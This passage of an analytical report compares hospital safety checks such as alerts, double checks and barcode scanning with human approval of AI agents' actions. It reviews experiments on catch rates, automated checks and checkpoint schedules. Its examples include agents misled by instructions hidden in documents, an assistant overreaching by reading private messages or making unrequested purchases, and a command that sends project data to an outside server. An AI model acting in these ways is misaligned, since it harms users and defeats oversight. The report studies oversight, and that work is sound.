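*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who got round the restriction by using a colleague's login or giving verbal orders, both of which create new risks. The revised guidance no longer recommends any limit. The original recommendation had a plausible mechanism and expert support, as does much of the friction that companies now add to agents.

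### Photographs and more distinctive names

Some of the most promising measures require no action from the doctor. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2,558,746 orders from a Boston emergency department that had begun to photograph patients at registration and display the photograph in the banner at the top of the record. Wrong-patient events occurred in 133 of every 100,000 orders when a photograph was displayed and 186 of every 100,000 when none was.

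The researchers did not randomly assign photographs to patients, so the two groups differed in other ways. The sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, but doctors also made fewer wrong-patient errors with them, so this difference should have made photographs look less useful than they are. When the researchers adjusted for this and other factors, the estimated reduction in the odds of an error grew from 28% to 43%. Unrecorded differences could still have influenced the result.

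Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found much the same in three children's hospitals. After adjustment, the odds of a wrong-patient event were 40% lower when the record had a photograph. The study covered 3.4 million ordering sessions but only 944 wrong-patient events, 90 of them with a photograph in the record. The researchers could not tell whether doctors had looked at the photographs, and they had none of babies under six months, who are probably the hardest patients to tell apart.

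For newborns, more distinctive names may help instead. Hospitals often register a baby as "Babygirl" plus a surname until the parents choose a name. One neonatal intensive care unit switched to names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl", and the odds of a wrong-patient event fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. The study compared results before and after the switch in that unit alone.

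A later study led by Adelman compared showing the patient's photograph in the banner with showing it in a pop-up window that the doctor had to click away. According to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), both reduced wrong-patient orders, and neither did significantly better than the other. Using both together reduced these errors slightly further, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adelman concluded that the pop-up was probably not worth the alert fatigue.

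So the time a safeguard takes is a poor guide to how well it works. Retyping took longer than clicking and prevented more errors, but a photograph that took no time seems to do about as well as retyping. This comparison is between a randomized trial and observational studies, so ranking retyping against the photograph would be rash.

### A drug alert that worked too well

Wrong-patient checks are for slips, where the doctor knows what they intended to do. Doctors may disagree with drug alerts, which concern the decision itself, so hospitals have tried making some alerts difficult or impossible to dismiss.

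In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested what they called a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The software blocked an order for both drugs unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed them. Clinicians in the control group had the hospital's usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist intervened.

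The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, which happened after 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. However, four patients in the hard-stop group waited for a drug they needed promptly, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months. The board had at first refused to allow the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously effective that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

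The alert led clinicians to drop 111 orders and delayed treatment four times, or about one delay for every 28 orders dropped. Some of those 28 would have caused bleeding, but probably not most, since the interaction only raises the risk. The trial was too small to compare the bleeding prevented with the treatment delayed. Its success measure was also incomplete, because a doctor who wrongly gave up on a necessary drug counted as a success.

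A companion trial at the same university suggests that the inconvenience was what mattered. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that required a response with a commercial one that did not, for another risky combination, warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Requiring a response made no difference, as clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the alerts that required one and 28% of those that didn't. The two trials used different drugs, so the results may also differ because doctors thought the painkillers less dangerous.

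Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider research in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. They counted an alert as a hard stop only if the user could not proceed at all or needed somebody else's permission. Most of the studies reported that hard stops changed clinicians' behaviour as intended. Fewer examined patients' health, and some found that care was delayed or that clinicians avoided the blocked procedure altogether. According to a summary in the trade publication TechTarget, clinicians accepted hard stops well in two studies, in one of them probably because the stops were rare. The reviewers also wanted hospitals to involve users in the design and to look actively for harm, which the Pennsylvania trial did but many ordinary installations presumably do not.

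### What override rates show

Clinicians can dismiss most drug alerts, and they usually do. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96% across the studies it reviewed. People often cite such figures as proof that alerts have failed.

The evidence that the volume of alerts is part of the problem comes mainly from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017). The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, covering drug alerts and reminders about routine care such as screening tests. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeats rose. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third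 of the reminders repeated something the clinician had already seen about the same patient that year.

The same study gives less support to the idea that people gradually stop noticing alerts. Acceptance of a new reminder did not decline in the months after its introduction, although it should have if habituation were the main cause. Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer alerts either. The problem seems to be how many alerts arrive together and how many contain nothing new. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, by contrast, people became less careful over three weeks even though they saw only a few warnings a day.

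Ancker's study is observational, and something other than alert fatigue may explain part of its result. Patients with several illnesses trigger more alerts, and their doctors may more often have a good reason to depart from the standard advice. For example, a doctor might decline five reminders because the patient has come in with chest pain.

Many overrides are correct. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. Reviewers who read a sample of the patients' records judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, ranging from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts, which is serious but only half the override rate. Since most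 overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, those alerts mostly need better information about the patient's allergies, while the kidney alerts need more attention from doctors.

Alerts can do better when their designers choose them carefully. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024) describes a pilot trial of alerts about a newer class of drugs against blood clots, whose right dose depends on the patient. The team tested the alerts with users and included only those that reflected a clear consensus about prescribing. Of 243 alerts, 83 (34.2%) led the prescriber to change the order. Interrupting a doctor three times to correct one prescription seems well worthwhile, provided that the corrections are right, even though the same result could be reported as a 66% override rate.

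The pilot also showed that when a doctor changed an order because of an alert, the software kept only the corrected version. The records therefore hid the original mistake, and anyone who judged the alerts from the stored orders alone would have missed the cases in which they worked. The team had to redesign the data collection to capture the first version of each order.

AHRQ PSNet, the same US agency's patient-safety site, summarises a review of 23 studies of interruptive drug alerts in hospitals. Seventeen of the studies found a statistically significant benefit. Alerts can evidently help even when clinicians override many of them.

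### When a second person checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose of a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it to the patient. Children's hospitals have done this for decades, because children's doses depend on weight and are easy to get wrong. The practice is similar to the rule that a second developer must approve a change to software.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded what kind of check took place. Without knowing the kind of check, a reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors.

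The study distinguished independent checks, in which the second nurse works out the answer alone, from primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. For example, the first nurse might ask, "That's 5 millilitres, isn't it?" Of the 3,563 doses for which the hospital required a double check, 92.5% received a primed check, 1% received an independent one, and the rest had an incomplete check or none.

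Among doses that required a double check, those that received one were about as likely to contain an error as those that didn't. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Compliance with the rule was above 90%, so auditors who checked only whether a second nurse had been present would have concluded that the safeguard was working very well.

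Only 36 of the required checks were independent, and there were few unchecked doses for comparison, so the study cannot show that independent checks are useless. Where the hospital left the decision to the nurses, the doses they chose to double-check had 29% lower odds of an error. Perhaps people check properly when they have a doubt of their own to resolve. Or perhaps the nurses who ask for a check are more careful, and the check itself may have contributed little. An observational study can't distinguish between these explanations.

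### Workarounds to barcode scanning

Barcode scanning moves the check from a colleague to a machine. Before giving a medicine, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the packet, and the software checks that they match the order. In principle, this removes the risk that a colleague will agree without really checking.

Koppel and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals through observation, interviews, meetings and computer logs, and identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses fixed copies of patients' barcodes to carts, scanners, doorjambs or their own belts, and scanned those instead. Others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them round together, which risks the mix-ups the system is meant to prevent. According to the logs, nurses overrode the software's alerts for 10.3% of medicines.

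Most of the 31 causes that the researchers listed were practical problems rather than carelessness. Barcodes were smudged or torn, batteries ran down, wireless connections dropped, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. When a patient needs a drug immediately and the scanner won't read the wristband, the nurse has to choose between following the procedure and giving the drug promptly. A spare barcode taped to the door for such occasions can also be used when the scanner works.

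The study documents how people evade a safeguard, but not how many patients were harmed as a result. Scanning can still work overall even when some staff work around it. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name were less than a third as common in facilities that used electronic identification as in those that used manual checks. The revised US guidance recommends that hospitals use scanning and monitor how staff use it in practice.

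### What carries over to supervising agents

The clinicians in these studies wrote the orders themselves. A doctor who opens the wrong record already knows which patient they meant, so the safeguard only has to make them check that the record is that patient's, and a few seconds are often enough. An operator reviewing an agent's command did not write it, so they have to work out what it does and whether it serves the task. Retyping part of the command would not tell them either of these things.

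The identity checks apply much better to the operator's own mistakes. Someone who tells an agent to delete a database and names the wrong one has made nearly the same slip as a doctor who enters an order in the wrong patient's record. Asking them to type the database's name could catch the mistake, as long as the prompt doesn't display the name for them to copy. Since photographs helped doctors, it may be worth trying a permanent, distinctive sign of which system the agent is working on, though none of these studies tested one. The checks worked even though wrong-patient orders are very rare (Columbia University estimated 58 per 100,000). People can apparently catch rare errors when the error conflicts with something they already have in mind.

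Drug alerts are software checks on a person's decision, whereas with an approval prompt a person checks the agent's decision. An operator who approves a request without much thought is therefore relying on the agent's judgment, not on their own as a doctor does when overriding an alert. Both may face too many interruptions, and Ancker's finding about repeated reminders probably applies to repeated prompts for the same approval. But there is no reason to expect the rates to match. A hard stop may also be less dangerous in software, where a blocked command can often wait an hour, although not if the agent is trying to restore a failed system.

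The second nurse in Westbrook's study may be the closest parallel to an operator, since both check work they did not prepare. An agent typically presents a command with a description of its purpose, so the operator's review is a primed check by design, and the hospital evidence for primed checks is poor. For an independent check, the operator would have to decide what the agent should do before seeing its proposal, which for most requests would take longer than doing the work by hand.

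## Experiments in which people approve an agent's actions one at a time

Two experiments published in August 2026 measured how often people refuse an agent's harmful requests. In one, testers of a coding agent refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. In the other, people who reviewed every action of a simulated personal assistant refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what caused it.

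### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the larger experiment before it made auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, the default setting. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Anthropic describes them as developers in a caption on its chart of the results. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

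Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The prompt changed only the displayed text, so approving it did no damage. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused.

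| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the check had gone first and a tester had then reviewed whatever it allowed, together they would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone. Testers refused only six (5%) of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, though six refusals are too few to be sure. A person who sees only a few requests might also do better than these testers, who were answering a stream of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on) themselves.

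The experiment had more than a thousand testers, so the figure of 13.6% is precise to within about two percentage points. It is less clear whether developers at work would do as badly. Testers may be less careful than developers, because a mistake in a throwaway environment has no consequences for them and somebody hired to do a coding task has little reason to stop and investigate. But they may also take more care than usual if they know they are being evaluated. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

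Each tester met only one planted command, which is fairly realistic but doesn't show whether some testers are better than others at catching them. Perhaps one tester in seven would catch nearly every dangerous command, or perhaps every tester would catch about one in seven. It would be worth finding out what the successful testers do only in the first case, because in the second they were no better than the rest.

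Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the automated check in this test, so readers can't tell how much harmless work each would have stopped. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands either. If they were chosen to match what Anthropic considers dangerous, the check had an advantage, because Anthropic built it to block such commands.

Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours, and in its announcement it promotes auto mode partly on the grounds that agents can work for longer without a person. Bias seems unlikely to account for the whole 75-point gap, but its size could change considerably with a different set of commands or a different prompt, since the people in the experiment read only one prompt design.

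### Whether the testers grew tired

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the check's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic says people "did worse" as sessions got longer, which suggests fatigue or habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers who saw it late were different people from those who saw it early.

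The reported refusal rates, 17% for testers who met the dangerous command early and 5% for those who met it late, could arise without any fatigue. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and quick ones refuse 5%, however long they have been working. If 60% of the early group are careful, that group refuses 17%. If the careful testers read so slowly that their sessions end before the 50th prompt, the late group contains only quick testers and refuses 5%.

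Whether something like this happened depends on how the vendor chose when to show the planted prompt, which Anthropic doesn't explain. If all sessions were long and the vendor chose the moment at random, the two groups would be comparable, and the earlier prompts would be the most likely cause of the fall. The size of the late group also matters, because if it contained 60 people, for example, 5% would be three refusals.

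The check's steady performance rules out the explanation that the late commands were more obscure, because the check would then probably have missed more of them too. But even a fair comparison couldn't show whether people missed more late commands because they were tired, had become habituated, or had reasonably concluded that an agent with 50 harmless requests behind it could be trusted with the next.

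A browser game provides better evidence on this point, though it is much less realistic. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 of their decisions. He grouped the plays by how many commands the player got through, to avoid comparing short sessions with long ones. In every group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. Differences between players can't easily explain a rise in missed threats within each group. However, the game is short, and Wauters points out that players may have rushed as time ran out.

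### A simulated day with a personal assistant

Yan studied 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry and would be unlikely to use a coding agent. Each received $10 for about 11 minutes. They supervised an AI assistant through one scripted day as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

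One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automated review, in which a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The model never blocked an action, unlike Anthropic's check. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". Five of the required actions fell outside these categories and ran without an approval prompt.

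| | Approving every action | Automated review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The people who had to approve each action allowed 94.1% of the required ones, so their better protection didn't come from refusing everything. Automated review allowed 96.9%, and Yan reports that the figure was also high with self-written rules.

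The rules removed about 40% of the prompts but saved much less time. People who had written rules spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything, but writing the rules took them about 31 seconds. The remaining 13-second saving could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people write the rules only once. That seems likely as long as the rules don't need frequent changes.

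Afterwards, participants rated five statements on a seven-point scale: that the process felt like hard work, that they were often unsure of their choices, that they felt in control, that they understood what each decision allowed, and that they would use the interface for a real assistant. The rules group did not differ reliably from either of the other groups on any of the five. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the one that let three-fifths of the overreach through. A company that tested these designs by asking users how they felt would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

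The automated review also provides a small test of whether people check more carefully when software filters out routine requests. It removed eight of the 18 prompts, none of which involved overreach, so the share that did rose from 39% to 70%. Participants with the filter had also heard that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which might have made them more careful. Yet they blocked slightly less overreach than the people who saw every prompt, though the difference may well be due to chance. The filter seems to have saved some time without improving attention. But 18 prompts in a few minutes probably tired nobody, and overreach was common even without the filter, so there was little room for attention to improve. A filter could still help people who face hundreds of prompts a day.

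### Why self-written rules protected people least

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule decides nothing in advance. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories.

This explains why the rules group was no better protected than people who approved every action. It was worse protected because its members approved a larger share of the overreach actions they were asked about. They approved 133 of 199, or 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved every action and 46.1% in the group with automated review. The rules group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

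Part of the difference in approval rates comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for a category, presumably the more cautious ones, saw no prompts about it, which left a more permissive set of people to answer them. This can't be the main explanation, because the 133 approvals amount to 54% of all 245 overreach actions in the group, including those that "never" rules blocked. In the group that had to review every action, people let only 40% of overreach actions through.

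Yan's data can't show why people became more permissive. Writing rules may have made them feel already protected, so they saw a prompt as proof that the system was working and their answer to it as a formality. An experiment could test this by giving some participants "ask" rules that somebody else had written.

Participants' stated preferences did not seem to predict their later behaviour reliably. Before the day started, everyone answered eight questions, two for each of the four categories, about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about first or never do. In 22 cases, members of the rules group answered "automatically" to both examples in a category or "never" to both, but they wrote the matching rule in only 11 of these cases. In 56 cases, a person said "never" to an example, wrote an "ask" rule for the category, and later saw a prompt for the matching action. They approved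 the action in 24 of these cases, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once.

Yan calls this a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Some of the reluctance to commit was sensible, because the categories were too broad for one fixed answer. "Never" on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, while "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. Participants chose "ask" in 53 of the 66 cases where their two answers about a category differed. In the private information category, however, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though they could not have known what the assistant would later try to read.

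More specific rules might help people commit to a rule. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient but still requires approval for new recipients. It could also show in advance which actions would trigger prompts again under an "ask" rule. The experiment tested neither idea.

It also assumed that the software always matched each action to the right rule, because Yan had assigned the actions to categories beforehand. A real product would have to categorise them itself. When Yan simulated "never" rules using a language model to categorise software tools, the model let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

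The evidence only partly supports the ranking of the three designs. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. The rules group's 14.5-point difference from the automated review group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited extra people only for the rules group after the original random assignment. Without them, its gap with the group that approved every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but the rules group had only 16 people.

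### Why the catch rates differ so much

The people in Yan's study who had to approve or refuse every action are the closest comparison to Anthropic's testers. They refused 59.6% of the actions that overreached, more than four times the testers' rate. An obvious explanation is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day, while Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command per session.

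Two further experiments, Wauters's game and the one in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, made harmful requests common, and their catch rates are also much higher than Anthropic's. In the second, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful. The harmful actions came from agents misled by instructions hidden in a document or email, not from ordinary overreach.

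| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, basic prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About two-thirds | No overall figure |

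The pattern fits the prevalence effect, but Anthropic's figures suggest that something else is also involved. Testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen relatively few harmless prompts. Learning during the session that dangerous commands were rare might explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not the much larger gap between 17% and 59.6%. Testers may have arrived expecting harmless prompts because they had used coding agents before, but the studies also differ in other ways.

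Yan's participants were instructed to make decisions as the assistant acted and had no other task, whereas Anthropic's testers also had coding work to do. Yan had also, in effect, told participants what to look for, because five of the eight preference questions described an assistant doing something that nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting a public update. Participants saw nearly the same actions minutes later in the simulated day.

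The requests also differed, because Yan described each action in plain language, while a coding agent's prompt may require the reader to understand a command. Wauters's results suggest that technical language isn't the main obstacle, since his players judged commands and missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as an instruction to delete everything on the machine. But they knew the game was about spotting threats, and many became overcautious. They blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. Only about one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

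The experiments also define a miss differently. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so approving one was a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's goals didn't require it, even if the participant was happy to have it done. Thirty of the 34 people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which is hard to see as a failure of attention. Excluding the phone call raises the group's catch rate from 59.6% to 67.6%, so the gap between the two main experiments' results is even larger than it looks.

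The information in the approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people using each.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
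| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

In many of the harmful cases, the problem lay in an earlier step, as when an agent asks to send an approved person a file that contains data the user wanted to keep private. Most of the improvement came from adding the missing facts, and the further gain from rearranging them could be due to chance. With the fuller screens, reviewers took roughly twice as long per decision, found the task considerably more demanding, and refused more harmless requests. People may accept that effort for 12 requests, but it would be a lot to ask if 12 arrived every few minutes.

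People also have to read the information. Wauters's players most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. They approved the command 64.7% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed the script, including a line that sent data to an outside server.

### What a test of the prevalence explanation would need

None of these experiments changed how common harmful requests were while keeping everything else the same. In research on data labelling, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) did vary the share of targets among the items that people labelled. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one part of the study, people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. Pooling more people's judgments then raised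 the miss rate, because most judgments of the targets were wrong. A majority vote among several inattentive operators could fail in the same way.

A test with agents could give everyone the same coding task and 90 prompts to answer, ending with the same harmful command. Participants would be randomly assigned to first see either 89 harmless prompts or 89 prompts that included, say, 30 harmful ones. Both groups would answer the same number of prompts, so they should be about equally tired, and a difference in their answers to the last prompt would come mainly from what they had seen before. Anthropic's experiment had only sessions in which the earlier prompts were all harmless, and Yan's had only sessions in which some were harmful.

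The researchers would also have to count how often each group refused harmless requests. If people who had seen many harmful commands refused more requests of every kind, they would have become more suspicious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If a company planted fake errors to keep its operators alert, the operators might likewise catch more errors but annoy people with needless refusals.

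Frequent harmful commands also reveal the study's purpose to participants. To separate the effects of rarity and surprise, the researchers could warn half of each group at the start that some commands would be harmful. If the warning alone made people who saw no earlier harmful commands perform nearly as well as the others, awareness would matter more than frequency, and reminding operators what to look for might be enough. If the warning made no difference, companies would have a stronger reason to filter out harmless requests before a person sees them.

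Such an experiment is affordable. Only one answer from each person would count, so detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% would take roughly 100 people in each of the four groups. That is well under half the number of testers Anthropic hired. Reproducing an operator's ordinary week would be much harder, because the work and files are the operator's own and there may be no harmful request at all.

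## Experiments with checkpoints, action traces and finished work

An operator who doesn't want to approve every action can check the agent's work at a few chosen points, or inspect the result once it finishes. Both approaches reduce interruptions, but each check covers more work, and an early mistake may already have spoiled later steps. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that less supervision only moves the work of checking. Someone still has to decide in advance what the agent may do, and afterwards validate the result and repair any damage.

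In the experiments so far, well-placed checkpoints saved people time. People who inspected finished work often missed its errors. Better displays of what the agent had done mainly made reviewers faster and more confident.

### How people trace an agent's mistake

For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The agents planned a trip, filled a shopping cart, turned invoices into a spreadsheet, edited an image and played the cooking video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of their first task, but only the results of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said they would rather do the work themselves.

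When a result looked wrong, people usually went through four stages. They checked whether the final screen matched what they wanted, then diagnosed the problem by reviewing the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They corrected the agent with a new instruction and waited while it redid everything from that step onwards. Of 40 runs, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

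In five runs, people failed to identify an error. Some of these cases were ambiguous, as when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In Overcooked, participants saw the agent go wrong but expected it to correct itself later, so they overlooked the original mistake. In two invoice runs, participants downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it by hand.

### Where to put a checkpoint

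Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a model that places checkpoints so as to minimise the expected time to a correct result. It needs the probability that each step succeeds and the time it takes to confirm a result, diagnose a step, correct a mistake and redo a step. Suppose the operator has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If these times are the same for every step, the expected remaining time is

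*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*_confirm + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *t*_diagnose + *t*_correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *t*_redo + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V* is the expected time still to come if all later checkpoints are in the best places, and it is zero once the operator has confirmed the last step. So the operator always pays for the confirmation. If all is well, they carry on from *j*. Otherwise they pay for the search, the correction and the repeated steps, and carry on from the last good step. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the task, which takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are. A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end.

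In an example task with two steps, each step succeeds 80% of the time. Confirming takes 5 seconds, diagnosing a step takes 5 seconds and redoing a step takes 30 seconds. Correction time can be ignored because the operator has to correct every mistake under either schedule.

If the operator checks after each step, the expected time for one step is *V* = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 30 + *V*), or 15 seconds, so two steps take 30. If they check only at the end, an error in step 1 (probability 0.2) means diagnosing one step and redoing two. An error that first appears in step 2 (probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) means diagnosing two steps and redoing one, plus the 15 seconds expected for a single step. The expected time for both steps is then *V* = 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + *V*) + 0.16 × (10 + 30 + 15), or 33.5 seconds. The extra check therefore saves 3.5 seconds here, but it would not save time if the agent were reliable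 enough.

| Each step succeeds | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 30.0 seconds | 33.5 seconds |
| 95% of the time | 14.2 seconds | 11.0 seconds |

The model assumes that an operator who checks will always see that something is wrong. It also counts every mistake only as lost time, but if step 4 sends an email to the wrong person, even a well-timed check after step 5 is not much use. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

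### Checkpoints compared with one check at the end

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university to supervise a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked tasks. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. The researchers copied the agent's mistakes, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, from real runs.

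Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 264.7 seconds they took with one check at the end. Checkpoints reduced the time by 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for Overcooked and 7.5% for image editing. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider the latest steps. They also spent less time diagnosing problems and waiting for the agent to redo its work.

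Checkpoints helped most when the agent went wrong early.

| When the mistake occurred | Change in time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Early in the task | About 29% less |
| In the middle | About 2% less |
| Late in the task | 4.5% more |

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work. The added stops clearly helped the supervisors, at least judging by their own reports and the time they took. But a single check at the end was a rather weak alternative. Nobody tested checkpoints at simple regular intervals, which participants might have liked just as much.

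The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers compared pairs of runs that both contained an error. (Each participant did one extra run without an error so that they wouldn't always expect one.) At the success rates the researchers assumed, 87.5% to 93% per step, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only add time to those runs.

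Waiting for the agent also made up 78% of the average task time. Participants had nothing else to do, so any reduction in waiting counted as time saved. An operator who answers email while the agent works would gain less from a shorter run and would have to come back more often.

### When agents make fewer mistakes

The case for frequent checkpoints depends heavily on how often the agent fails. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, Zhou and colleagues' model put a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less. The number of checks fell rapidly when the success rate rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

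Agents have become much more reliable since the research the paper draws on. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% on benchmarks such as OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday computer tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of the tasks in the test's verified version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). If a task had 16 equally difficult steps, an 86% chance of completing it would imply a success rate of just over 99% per step. At about that rate, a single check at the end is the best choice under the paper's model.

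But people also give better agents longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer test, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. Both are partial scores, not the share of tasks the agents finished. When a mistake in the fifth minute can waste the next 35, an early checkpoint may still be well worth a few seconds.

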